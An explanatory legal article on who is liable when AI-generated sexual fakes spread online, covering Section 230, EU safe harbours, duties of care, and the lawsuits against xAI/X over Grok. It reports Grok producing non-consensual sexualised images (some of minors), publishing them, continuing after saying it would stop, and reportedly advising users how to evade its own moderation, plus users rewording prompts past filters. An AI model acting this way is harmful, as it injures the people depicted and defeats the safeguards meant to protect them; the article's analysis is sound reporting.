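# Who is liable when people use AI outputs to harm others and spread them online: AI providers, hosts, ad networks and search engines

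## From prompt to audience: the companies involved and the rules that apply to them

Liability for harmful AI outputs concerns who is legally responsible when a person uses an AI system to make something that injures someone else. Courts have faced similar questions for centuries, dividing responsibility for a libel among its author, printer and seller. In the 1990s they began to do the same for people who write messages online and the companies that display them. AI adds a company that produces the text or picture at a customer's request. American and European law approach the question differently, and most of the lawsuits and statutes that test these approaches date from 2025 and 2026.

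In an invented example, a man takes an ordinary photograph of an adult colleague from her social media page, uploads it to an AI service and asks for a picture of her naked. The service returns a convincing fake, which he posts on a social network under her name. The operator of a gallery site that collects such pictures copies it from there. An advertising network sells the space beside it on the gallery site and also runs advertisements for the AI service. A search engine indexes the gallery's page, so a search for the colleague's name shows the fake near the top of the results. She wants the picture removed from all of these places, and she wants somebody to pay for the harm.

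The man is the *user*, the person who asks the model for the harmful output and is often the first to post it. The company behind the AI service is the *AI provider*. It might offer its model through a website or app, as here, or as a downloadable file. The social network, the advertising network and the search engine are *intermediaries*, companies that carry, store, promote or find content that other people supply. A social network is also a *host*, since it stores and shows what its users upload. It is doubtful that the gallery site is a host, because nobody uploaded the picture to it. *Redistribution* is everything that happens to the picture after the man first posts it (copying, advertising and indexing).

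For each company, a court will want to know whether it created the content, whether it knew about it, and whether it could have prevented the harm. The AI provider generated the picture, though perhaps no employee ever saw it. The social network didn't create the picture, but it knows about it from the moment the colleague complains. Liability depends mostly on who created the content under American law on online services, on what the company knew under European law, and on what it could have prevented under the law of negligence.

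### Direct and secondary liability

Anyone who personally commits a wrong is directly liable for it. The man is directly liable whether the colleague sues him for invading her privacy or a prosecutor charges him under a law on intimate images. *Secondary liability* is responsibility for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong, and it usually requires proof of the helper's state of mind. The law firm Thompson Coburn explains in *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) that a copyright owner must prove intent against a company whose customers infringed, but not against a direct infringer.

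The US Supreme Court set that bar high on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for Sony had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers whom it linked to piracy, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury had awarded $1 billion, but the Court ruled for Cox. As Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports, a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox's knowledge of what some subscribers did was not enough to make it liable.

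If courts reasoned the same way about the fake picture, they would rarely hold a general-purpose image service liable for helping the man. The provider of a *nudification tool*, an AI system that produces false naked or sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, would be much easier to hold liable. The parallel is loose, though, because *Cox* concerned copyright, and in other cases of aiding a wrong American courts generally look for knowing and substantial help. A plaintiff who can show that the AI provider itself made the unlawful image does not have to meet either test, because her claim is then direct. Lawsuits against AI providers therefore often depend on what "made" means.

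### Publishers, distributors and Section 230

Defamation law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper chooses what it prints, so it is as liable for a libel in a reader's letter as for one written by its own staff. A bookshop cannot read everything on its shelves, so it is liable only if it knew of the libel or had reason to know. In the early 1990s it was unclear which of the two an online service resembled, and two New York cases gave answers that were hard to reconcile. CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory publication because it had no opportunity to review the contents before they went online. Prodigy, which deleted messages it found offensive from its message boards, lost in 1995 because the court held that editing at all made it a publisher, liable even for a libel it had missed. Prodigy was receiving more than 60,000 messages a day, and it told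 the court that if it had to choose between being liable for all of them and deleting none, it would delete none.

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Act in 1996 to spare online services that choice. Judge Kozinski (2008) recounts this history in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* and concludes that Congress meant to protect services when they remove other people's content, not when they create content. In the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, subsection (c)(1) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from another content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided online.

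The words "in whole or in part" mean that two parties can be responsible for the same item. The man's share in the fake therefore does not by itself clear the company whose model drew it, though lawyers still dispute whether Section 230 covers AI outputs at all. The words "or user" extend the protection to an individual who merely passes on what somebody else wrote, but they don't protect the man, because he had the picture made and put it online himself.

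Congress did not mention distributors, and a federal appeals court soon had to decide whether distributor liability had survived. An unidentified person had posted defamatory messages about Kenneth Zeran on America Online (AOL). Zeran claimed that AOL had unreasonably delayed removing them, refused to post retractions and failed to screen for similar messages afterwards (Wilkinson, 1997, *Zeran v. America Online*). He argued that AOL was liable as a distributor because it had notice of the messages. The court disagreed, holding that AOL was legally a publisher and that a complaint did not change that, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, and many other courts have followed. In the Florida Supreme Court's *Doe v. AOL*, a later plaintiff relied on the distributor rule in the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, and also lost.

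So an American host can know about an unlawful post, leave it up, and still be protected from most civil claims. Of the American rules, this one is the hardest on the colleague. Her complaint to the social network would not have affected its liability under ordinary tort law, and Congress had to pass a separate statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, to require platforms to remove pictures like hers.

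The *material contribution* test, from Kozinski's opinion, sets the limit of the protection. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose from menus which sorts of people they would live with. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had no protection for its questions, the answers it required, or a search and email system that hid listings based on those answers. The site did have protection for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers had typed openly racist preferences, because it had neither asked for those preferences nor shaped them. On this reading, a website helps to develop unlawful content only "if it contributes materially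 to the alleged illegality of the conduct".

Kozinski wrote that an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork". He also wrote that an ordinary search engine contributes nothing unlawful when a person searches for "white roommate". He thought courts should resolve close cases in favour of the website, or clever lawyers would make the section meaningless. Judge McKeown, dissenting in part with two colleagues, thought the majority's ruling had already done much to weaken the section. She argued that sorting and searching other people's information was what online services did, and that Congress had meant to protect it even where a company could not lawfully do the same thing offline.

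Under this test, Section 230 protects the social network in the example because it provided only an empty box, which the man filled. The search engine is in much the same position, but the gallery site is not. Discussing an earlier case about an email newsletter, Kozinski wrote that an editor who publishes material he does not believe anyone sent him for posting has himself decided to publish it, and so counts as a developer. At least in the Ninth Circuit, a site that fetches its own pictures therefore has a weak claim to Section 230 protection, though its claim would be strong if it waited for users to upload the same pictures.

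Under subsection (e), the protection does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under those that conflict with it. A state can therefore punish the man for the fake but will struggle to hold the social network liable for hosting it. Appeals courts have disagreed over whether the intellectual property exception includes state rights in a person's likeness. If it does, a likeness claim might be one of the colleague's better ones.

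In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230, which lawyers often call an immunity, "provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of encouraging addictive behaviour and failing to protect young users. When the trial judge allowed many of the claims to proceed, Meta appealed at once, arguing that the statute spared it the trial as well as the damages. Defendants must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing, and the panel dismissed the appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Congress says so plainly when it wants to spare somebody a trial, as it did for certain antitrust and public health claims. Meta pointed to the words "no cause of action may be brought", but Nguyen read them as part of a rule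 about conflicting state laws that deliberately repeats itself in places. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016.

Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a company that fails to have a case dismissed must now usually go through evidence gathering, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers its Section 230 defence. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects that this makes early dismissal harder for services of every size and calls the result absurd. The objection has some support in the court's past, since Kozinski read the section in 2008 as sparing websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The Ninth Circuit answered that it had used the word "immunity" loosely and had never decided this point.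 Cope's headline overstates the change a little, since trial judges can still dismiss weak claims at the outset and can give permission for an early appeal. The panel also repeated that Section 230 bars any claim based on a duty that would require a company to monitor third-party content.

### The European safe harbours

In the European Union knowledge matters far more. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation of 2022, keeps a set of *safe harbours* from an EU directive of 2000. A safe harbour is a rule that frees an intermediary from liability for other people's content, usually on conditions. The conditions grow stricter the more a company has to do with the material, as the text from the Council of the European Union shows:

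- A conduit, such as an internet access provider, transmits information or gives access to a network. Under Article 4 it is not liable as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content.
- A cache keeps temporary copies so that the network runs faster. Under Article 5 it must leave the content unaltered, and must delete its copy on learning that the original is gone or that a court or authority has ordered its removal.
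- A host stores information at a user's request. Under Article 6 it is not liable while it has no actual knowledge of the illegal content and, where somebody claims damages, no awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it.

Even a company that meets these conditions may face a court order to end or prevent an infringement.

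Under Article 16, every host must give the public an easy way to report specific items. A report counts as knowledge of an item if a diligent host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the item is illegal. A complaint from the colleague with a link, a statement that the picture is a fake and her word that she never consented ought to meet that standard in most cases. A host does not acquire knowledge merely because it is generally aware that some users post illegal things, or because its software indexes and recommends what they post. Removing specific content in response to a complaint is known as *notice and takedown*, and in the EU the complaint has the legal effect that AOL escaped in *Zeran*.

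Article 7 addresses the problem Prodigy faced by ensuring that a host does not lose its safe harbour just because it searches for illegal content in good faith. Under Article 8, member states may not impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order a host to act against a particular picture, but the host has no general duty to look for further copies. This makes Article 8 the most harmful of these rules for a victim whose picture is already spreading.

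The safe harbours also require neutrality. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces this condition to two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, *Google France*, on advertisements that a search engine sold against keywords, and *L'Oréal v eBay*, on an online marketplace. A company loses this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. It also loses it by deliberately working with its users to break the law, for instance by offering a service whose main purpose is to facilitate illegal activity. That example comes from the preamble to the DSA and seems to fit nudification tools, though it was written before they became widespread. An ordinary AI provider has a different difficulty, because the hosting safe harbour protects information that a user supplied. The man supplied a photograph of a clothed woman, but the company's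 own model generated the nude image.

Losing a safe harbour does not make a company liable. According to the preamble, these rules only determine when an intermediary cannot be held liable, and leave it to other European or national law to determine when it can. If a host ignores the colleague's complaint, it loses its safe harbour, but she must still find a law that it broke. Data protection law, which the DSA leaves untouched, is one candidate. Some scholars still think the exemption has grown too broad. Van de Kerkhof argues in *To Host or Not to Host* that it seems to be widening even though hosts' role in public debate and their methods of moderation have changed greatly since 2000.

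### The American takedown system for copyright

The United States has a conditional safe harbour like Europe's, but only for copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects conduits, caches, hosts and search engines from paying damages for their users' infringements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that all of them except conduits must remove material expeditiously once they receive a proper notice. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the company then restores it after ten to fourteen business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. Only the owner or an authorised agent can send the original notice, and the owner is normally whoever took the photograph. The colleague can plausibly claim that the fake copies her work if the man made it from a selfie, but she most likely cannot use the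 system if a friend took the picture. For years this was one of the few quick remedies for American victims of sexual images.

### Duties of care

A *duty of care* is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A company owes it before anyone complains, whereas a safe harbour comes into play after something unlawful has appeared. In negligence law, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her such a duty, failed to act as a reasonable person or company would have, and caused her injury through that failure. Suppose the AI provider's own tests had shown that its service would digitally undress almost anyone on request, and that a simple filter would have stopped most such requests. The colleague would argue that the harm to her was foreseeable and easy to prevent. The provider would reply that the man chose to do wrong, and it would have some legal support, because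 common-law courts hesitate to make one person responsible for controlling another. That reply is weaker for an AI provider than for a host, because the provider's own system made the image. Plaintiffs who sue over AI systems as defective products make the same argument.

Legislators can also write the duty into a statute that lists the steps a company must take and lets a regulator fine it for skipping them, without any victim having to prove causation. Chapter III of the DSA does this through its "due diligence obligations". Hosts must run a reporting system, give reasons when they remove something, and tell the police when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks their services create and take measures to reduce them. Keller and Barata, in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and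 of the Council*, describe the DSA as a source of both immunities and obligations. A platform can break its statutory duties and keep its safe harbour for a particular picture, or meet those duties and still lose the safe harbour.

A safe harbour protects a host better the less the host knows about a given picture, but a company with a duty of care may breach that duty by not looking. In Europe, Article 8 limits how far a duty can require general monitoring. In the United States, Section 230 sets a similar limit for claims about content that other people supply, which leaves much more room for duties covering what a company makes or designs itself.

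The man is directly liable on both sides of the Atlantic, if the colleague can find him and he can pay. For the companies the starting positions are these:

| Company | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Unsettled; without Section 230, ordinary tort and state law apply | Safe harbours fit poorly, because its own model produced the fake; other EU and national law decide |
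| Social network (host) | Section 230 protects it from most civil and state claims, even after a complaint; federal law adds a removal duty for intimate images | Not liable until it knows of the picture, then must remove it quickly; no general duty to monitor |
| Gallery site that copied the picture itself | Weak claim to Section 230, since nobody submitted the picture | No hosting safe harbour for material it fetched itself |
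| Advertising network | Section 230 covers advertisements that others supply, unless it helps to make them unlawful; for funding the gallery, a plaintiff must prove secondary liability | Paid listings count as hosting if the network stays neutral; for funding the gallery, national law decides |
| Search engine | Section 230 protects ordinary results | May claim a safe harbour; which one depends on how the service works technically |

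## Grok on X: the same company makes the image and hosts it

In the invented example, the AI provider and the social network are separate companies, and each can blame the other. In the case of X, formerly Twitter, one group owns both. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and bought X in March 2025. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. In late December 2025, X let all its users have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Within days, many were using it to undress strangers in photos. More than a dozen individuals, a city and two states have since sued, and regulators in several countries have opened investigations.

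### How the editor worked

A user could reply to a photograph in someone's post, tag @grok and type an instruction such as "Remove her clothes", which the plaintiffs quote in a California case, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Grok altered the photograph and posted the result publicly, from its own account, in the same conversation. X also had an "edit image" button, which worked on existing posts and on photographs the user uploaded. Many AI tools show a picture only to the person who asked for it, but X published Grok's by default, as Baltimore's lawyers stress in the city's *Complaint* (2026). The separate Grok app and website did similar work outside the public feed, and WIRED reporters found the results there far more explicit.

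The companies changed the rules several times. The dates below come from Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which opened the California case, and from the companies' announcements.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Paying X users can tag @grok to make or edit an image |
| 4 August 2025 | xAI launches Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for nudity |
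| 24 December 2025 | X opens image editing by @grok to all users, free of charge |
| 8 January 2026 | X restricts it to paying subscribers; the app and website keep similar functions |
| 14–15 January 2026 | X announces a block on @grok edits that put real people in revealing clothing; xAI blocks users from generating such pictures "where it's illegal" |

Musk joined in on 31 December by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the city's lawyers argue that this showed users the practice was welcome. They cite New York Times figures of about 300,000 Grok images in the nine days before the post and nearly 600,000 a day after it. The timing suggests the post had an effect, but X had opened the editor to everyone only a week earlier and the trend was already spreading, so some of the increase would probably have come anyway.

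After 8 January, non-paying users received a message that image generation was for subscribers, with a link to buy a subscription. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that requests did not slow down, but their own figures suggest that use may have fallen. One analysis, reported on 7 January, found that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexual or "undressing" images an hour, and another found 1,500 an hour on 9 January. If the two analysts counted the same things, the paywall removed most of the traffic and the company earned money from the rest. The January blocks also had gaps. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users warned it that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

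### How many images

The published totals are estimates by outsiders. The New York Times counted 4.4 million Grok images on X in nine days and judged that at least 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a longer period and a wider definition that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). From that sample it estimated that about 3 million images, or 65%, were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. Lawyers in the California case set the 65% beside the newspaper's 4.4 million, but it is a share of the Center's 4.6 million.

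The figure for children is the least certain. It is half of one per cent of all the images, which implies about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true total about a fifth higher or lower. Somebody also had to judge each subject's age from the picture. Some of the sexualised images may also be lawful. A fake picture of an adult in a bikini may be humiliating and still fall outside many statutes on intimate images, and a few subjects had asked for their own pictures. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, traced the trend to adult performers who used Grok on photographs of themselves. Still, even the cautious newspaper count comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

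Oregon's lawyers also rely on the rise in reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the American national clearing house, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats this increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but it could also reflect better detection.

### Whose picture is it?

Section 230 covers only information from *another* content provider, and American courts have not decided whether a picture that a model makes at a user's request qualifies. Swift (2026) wrote in January, in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, that an answer might come soon. Seven months later, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still listed the question among those that courts would have to answer for the first time.

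The argument for protection starts with the user, who chose the victim, picked the photograph and typed the instruction. The software carried it out, as a photo editor would. Courts have protected broadly similar software. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, cites two appeals court rulings, *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, which protected algorithms that recommended posts and groups to users. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in California held that a site does not lose its protection by using AI to moderate. A lawyer for the companies could also cite what Kozinski wrote about ordinary search engines.

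Plaintiffs answer that those systems sorted or removed things that people had already written. Supporters of this view include Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section (Brown 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Cox holds that a company that helped to create the content has no immunity, which rules out a defence for chatbots. His opinion is some evidence of what the drafters intended, though courts interpret the words that Congress passed. The law professor Jess Miers reaches a similar result by arguing that developers control their systems tightly, so they are at least partly the creators of the output. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has pointed out that if the law treated the chatbot itself as the "other" content provider, a person whom it libelled would have nobody to sue. That gap is narrower in the Grok cases because there is always a user, but the user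 is often anonymous and seldom has much money.

The nearest precedents concern advertising. In *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal court in northern California considered ads that other people supplied and Meta's generative tools enhanced or revised. The court treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its Section 230 protection as a question of fact, and set no fixed rule. Judges in the same district are now hearing the Grok class action, so xAI may find it hard to end that case on Section 230 grounds before the parties have gathered evidence.

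Under the material contribution test from *Roommates.com*, a court would first identify the content that caused the harm. That is the altered picture, because the original photograph was lawful and the victim is not suing over the typed instruction.

The picture is unlawful because it shows an identifiable person naked, or in a sexual pose, without her consent. The user asked for the image and the photograph provided her face, but the model generated her body, because the user had no picture of it.

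The hard question is whether drawing the body counts as a material contribution when somebody else asked for it. Kozinski's example of the editor who deletes the word "not" favours the plaintiffs, since there too a change by the service turned something harmless into something actionable, though the editor made the change on his own initiative. *Roommates.com* also gives the companies an argument, because that site *required* its subscribers to state discriminatory preferences and Grok required nothing from anybody. On that view, Grok's prompt is like the site's blank "Additional Comments" box, for which the site kept its protection. But that box displayed only what subscribers typed into it, whereas Grok responded to the words "Remove her clothes" by making a new image.

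How much the user asked for must also matter. A reporter who tried Grok Imagine in August 2025 received topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without having asked for nudity, so the unlawful part did not come from the user. Another user might keep rewording a request until it gets past a filter. Miers thinks it hard to justify liability when a company took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately defeated them. That is a sensible view of fault, but it fits the law of negligence better than Section 230, which depends on who created the content and counts anyone responsible "in part" as a creator. A user who gets past a filter is still not the sole author of a picture that the model drew. Eric Goldman, another law professor, has suggested that courts may end up treating user and model as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. Under the current text of Section 230, that would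 leave the AI provider unprotected. Miers favours a new immunity designed for works of mixed authorship, which would require an act of Congress.

### Making it and hosting it

Once the picture exists, the companies also store it and show it to people. Claims about storing and showing a picture can have a different outcome from claims about making the same picture.

If a user makes a fake with another company's tool and uploads it to X, X has the same protection as the social network in the invented example. If he makes the fake in the Grok app and posts it from his own account, xAI can expect a claim for making the picture, but X Corp., the subsidiary that runs the social network, can still say that it only stored what a user sent. In the third case, the @grok account posts the picture itself, as it did in the public threads of January, so no user uploads it. X Corp. might argue that it keeps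 its protection even here, because xAI is a separate company in law and therefore "another" content provider. That argument follows the words of the statute, but it would let a corporate group escape liability for hosting its own material by putting the model and the website in different subsidiaries. Baltimore's lawyers try to counter it by alleging that the companies acted jointly in running and promoting Grok. The plaintiffs in the California class action took the simpler course of suing only the xAI companies, at least in their original complaint.

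The separation matters most to people who asked for removal. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later, according to Silverman's account of figures from the Oregon Department of Justice. Under *Zeran*, an American host keeps its protection even after a complaint, so slow removal alone would give a victim little basis to sue if a user had posted the picture. If @grok posted it, the delay can add to a claim against the company that made the picture. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove such pictures on request.

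Grok can also generate an image that X never hosts. One of the California plaintiffs, who does not appear to use X, learned in February 2026 that police had arrested her father on charges involving child abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual ones. The images never appeared on X. Her claim concerns only the generation of the images, so it is hard to see how it treats xAI as the publisher of anybody's post.

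### The victims' lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her claims that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI left the results up after she asked publicly and privately for their removal. She says Grok had replied that it would stop, but that it then produced many more such images and X ended her account's earnings.

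Her main theory is that Grok is a defective product. Baldocchi explains that under New York law the plaintiff must show that xAI marketed a product that was not reasonably safe as designed and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, and the jury then weighs the product's usefulness against its danger. This theory helps her because it concerns xAI's own engineering, so she need not ask a court to treat the company as the publisher of a user's words. She also argues that Grok is a public nuisance and that its output is xAI's own creation. One difficulty with the defect theory is that a defective product usually does something its buyer did not want, whereas Grok gave its customers the pictures they requested and the injury fell on someone else. The jury would therefore have to weigh the customers' amusement against harm to people who never agreed to take part.

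No court has ruled on these points. xAI had the case moved to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that X's user agreement barred her from suing in New York. A New York federal judge ordered her case transferred to Texas and in July 2026 refused to delay the move while she sought help from the appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

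The proposed class action began on 23 January 2026 in San José, in the Northern District of California. The first plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on 2 January and found Grok's altered version on X the next day. By July there were four plaintiffs, including a man who had posted a shirtless picture. ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* lists their legal theories as design defects, manufacturing defects, and negligence in failing to use standard safety measures.

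The negligence claim depends on what other AI companies do. The plaintiffs' lawyers describe five precautions a developer can take: remove sexual and abusive pictures from the training data, hire outside experts to attack the system before release, run software that rejects suspicious requests, give the model standing instructions against fakes of real people, and check each finished picture before anyone sees it. They allege that OpenAI and Google use measures like these and that xAI neglected them. They quote xAI's published instructions to Grok, which told the model that it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless stated otherwise. Separate instructions ruled out child abuse material, but the lawyers say nothing ruled out fakes of adult women.

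Common practice in an industry is good evidence of what a reasonable company would do, and it also helps to show causation. Each plaintiff only has to show that reasonable care would probably have stopped her own picture, and a request as blunt as "Remove her clothes" is the easiest kind to catch. The plaintiffs' lawyers go too far when they say that any one of several precautions would have prevented the fakes altogether, because no filter catches everything. The companies now say that they screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every output afterwards. Federal rules generally stop plaintiffs from using safeguards added later to prove earlier negligence, but allow them as evidence that the safeguards were possible, if the company disputes that.

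So far the two sides have argued about where the case should be heard. X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas since November 2024, and xAI wants the case moved there. It says that the three plaintiffs who use X clicked "Got it" on a notice of the new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no picture of the sign-up screens, and that the terms one plaintiff accepted in 2009 did not bind him to later versions. xAI has also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings. He had not ruled on either request when KQED reported on the dispute at the end of July. He let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). If clauses like X's bind the people in the pictures, victims could have to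 sue in a court of the company's choosing, but only if they have X accounts.

Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in a California federal court in March 2026, alleging that people used Grok to turn photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) presents the suit as a possible test of Section 230. The facts alleged are close to those of the invented example. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one girl's source photographs came from a school yearbook and a homecoming event, and that the abusers spread the results online. Appearing in a yearbook does not involve uploading anything to an AI service or agreeing to anyone's terms. Miers's point about users who defeat reasonable safeguards could matter here, depending on how the abusers obtained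 the generated images.

The plaintiff in a later proposed class action alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove this, xAI will struggle to present the model as a neutral tool, because the company would have used earlier abusive images to train it to make more.

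In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing SpaceX over sexualised images of her that Grok users made. The company argues that an obviously fictitious AI image cannot breach anyone's right to privacy, whoever made it. If a court accepted this, it would give much broader protection than Section 230, because it would also protect the users who made the images. The argument would work best for the crudest fakes.

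### Why the states sue over promises

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Virginia filed in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County, each against SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies that used to be called xAI. Both states rely on consumer protection statutes rather than intimate-image law, and mainly allege that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok and X were.

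The clearest account of the promises is in Baltimore's case, which began eight months earlier under a city ordinance on the same theory. In its rules, X declared "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and banned intimate pictures without the subject's consent. X's chief executive repeated the policy to the US Senate in 2024 and said that it could cover computer-generated images. xAI's acceptable use policy forbade users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The city's lawyers contrast these statements with what Grok was posting on X. They also quote a web page that says spicy mode does not accept photographs of real people, but this example is weaker because the page is outside the companies' main websites, so the city may have to prove that the defendants were behind it.

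Suing over promises avoids most of the dispute about authorship. X wrote its own rules, so there is no other content provider, and a state can prove that a safety claim was false without settling whether the user or the model made a particular picture. Baltimore's lawyers say their claims arise from the defendants' "own deceptive and unfair commercial conduct". Under the Maryland law on which the ordinance draws, the city also does not have to prove that any consumer was misled. Virginia has a helpful ruling from the same Richmond court. In October 2025 Judge Richard Campbell held that Section 230 did not bar the state's consumer protection suit against TikTok and allowed it to proceed, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia's Lawsuit Against TikTok Gets Green Light to Proceed in State Court* (2025). That ruling does not bind other trial judges, and Virginia still has to prove its facts.

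Virginia's investigators tested Grok and report that its moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot even advised users which words to avoid to get past it. The state says that the companies overstated their safeguards and hid the risks. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Virginia seeks a court order, repayment to consumers, the companies' gains from any violations and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. Oregon law allows up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation, so the total will depend heavily on how the judge counts.

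The theory protects only consumers of X and Grok, and the teenager in the yearbook may not be one. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a service that openly advertised fake nudes of strangers would not deceive anyone. Oregon tries to address this with a second claim, that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unconscionable whatever the companies had said. That claim is closer to a duty of care, and Section 230 is more likely to matter there, at least to the extent that Oregon objects to X's hosting as well as Grok's design.

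The companies did not address the lawsuits directly. In a statement on the day of the filings, X's safety team said that people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had knowingly broken the terms of service and gone to great lengths to get round the safeguards. It added that the group had promptly tightened its protections, that it notifies the police, and that it wants the abusers prosecuted. SpaceX is suing at least two people for misusing Grok, including Terry Harwood, whose case comes up again in the discussion of who bears the cost.

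This reply is strongest for the period after mid-January, when there were real obstacles and some users traded tricks for avoiding them, such as asking for "artistic nudity". It is weaker for the two weeks before, when by the plaintiffs' account a short public request was often enough. It also conflicts with the promises to the public that Grok and X had zero tolerance, which were less accurate the more easily users could get round the safeguards. Musk posted on 14 January that, with adult content enabled, Grok should show the upper bodies of imaginary adults but not of real ones. That rule was workable on paper, but the February test by Reuters suggests that the model did not follow it.

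### What the regulators are asking

Other American authorities acted earlier and with less force. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI an order to stop. Thirty-five attorneys general of states and territories, including Gordon C. Rhea of the U.S. Virgin Islands, jointly demanded further safeguards (U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice, *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*). Such a letter cannot compel a company to act, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

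European regulators, unlike American ones, can enforce a duty on the largest platforms to assess risks in advance. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to identify and assess the *systemic risks* that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service "and its related systems". These include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The platform must do this every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to affect those risks critically. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, and outside auditors check its compliance. Regulators can find a breach of these duties without deciding who created a given picture.

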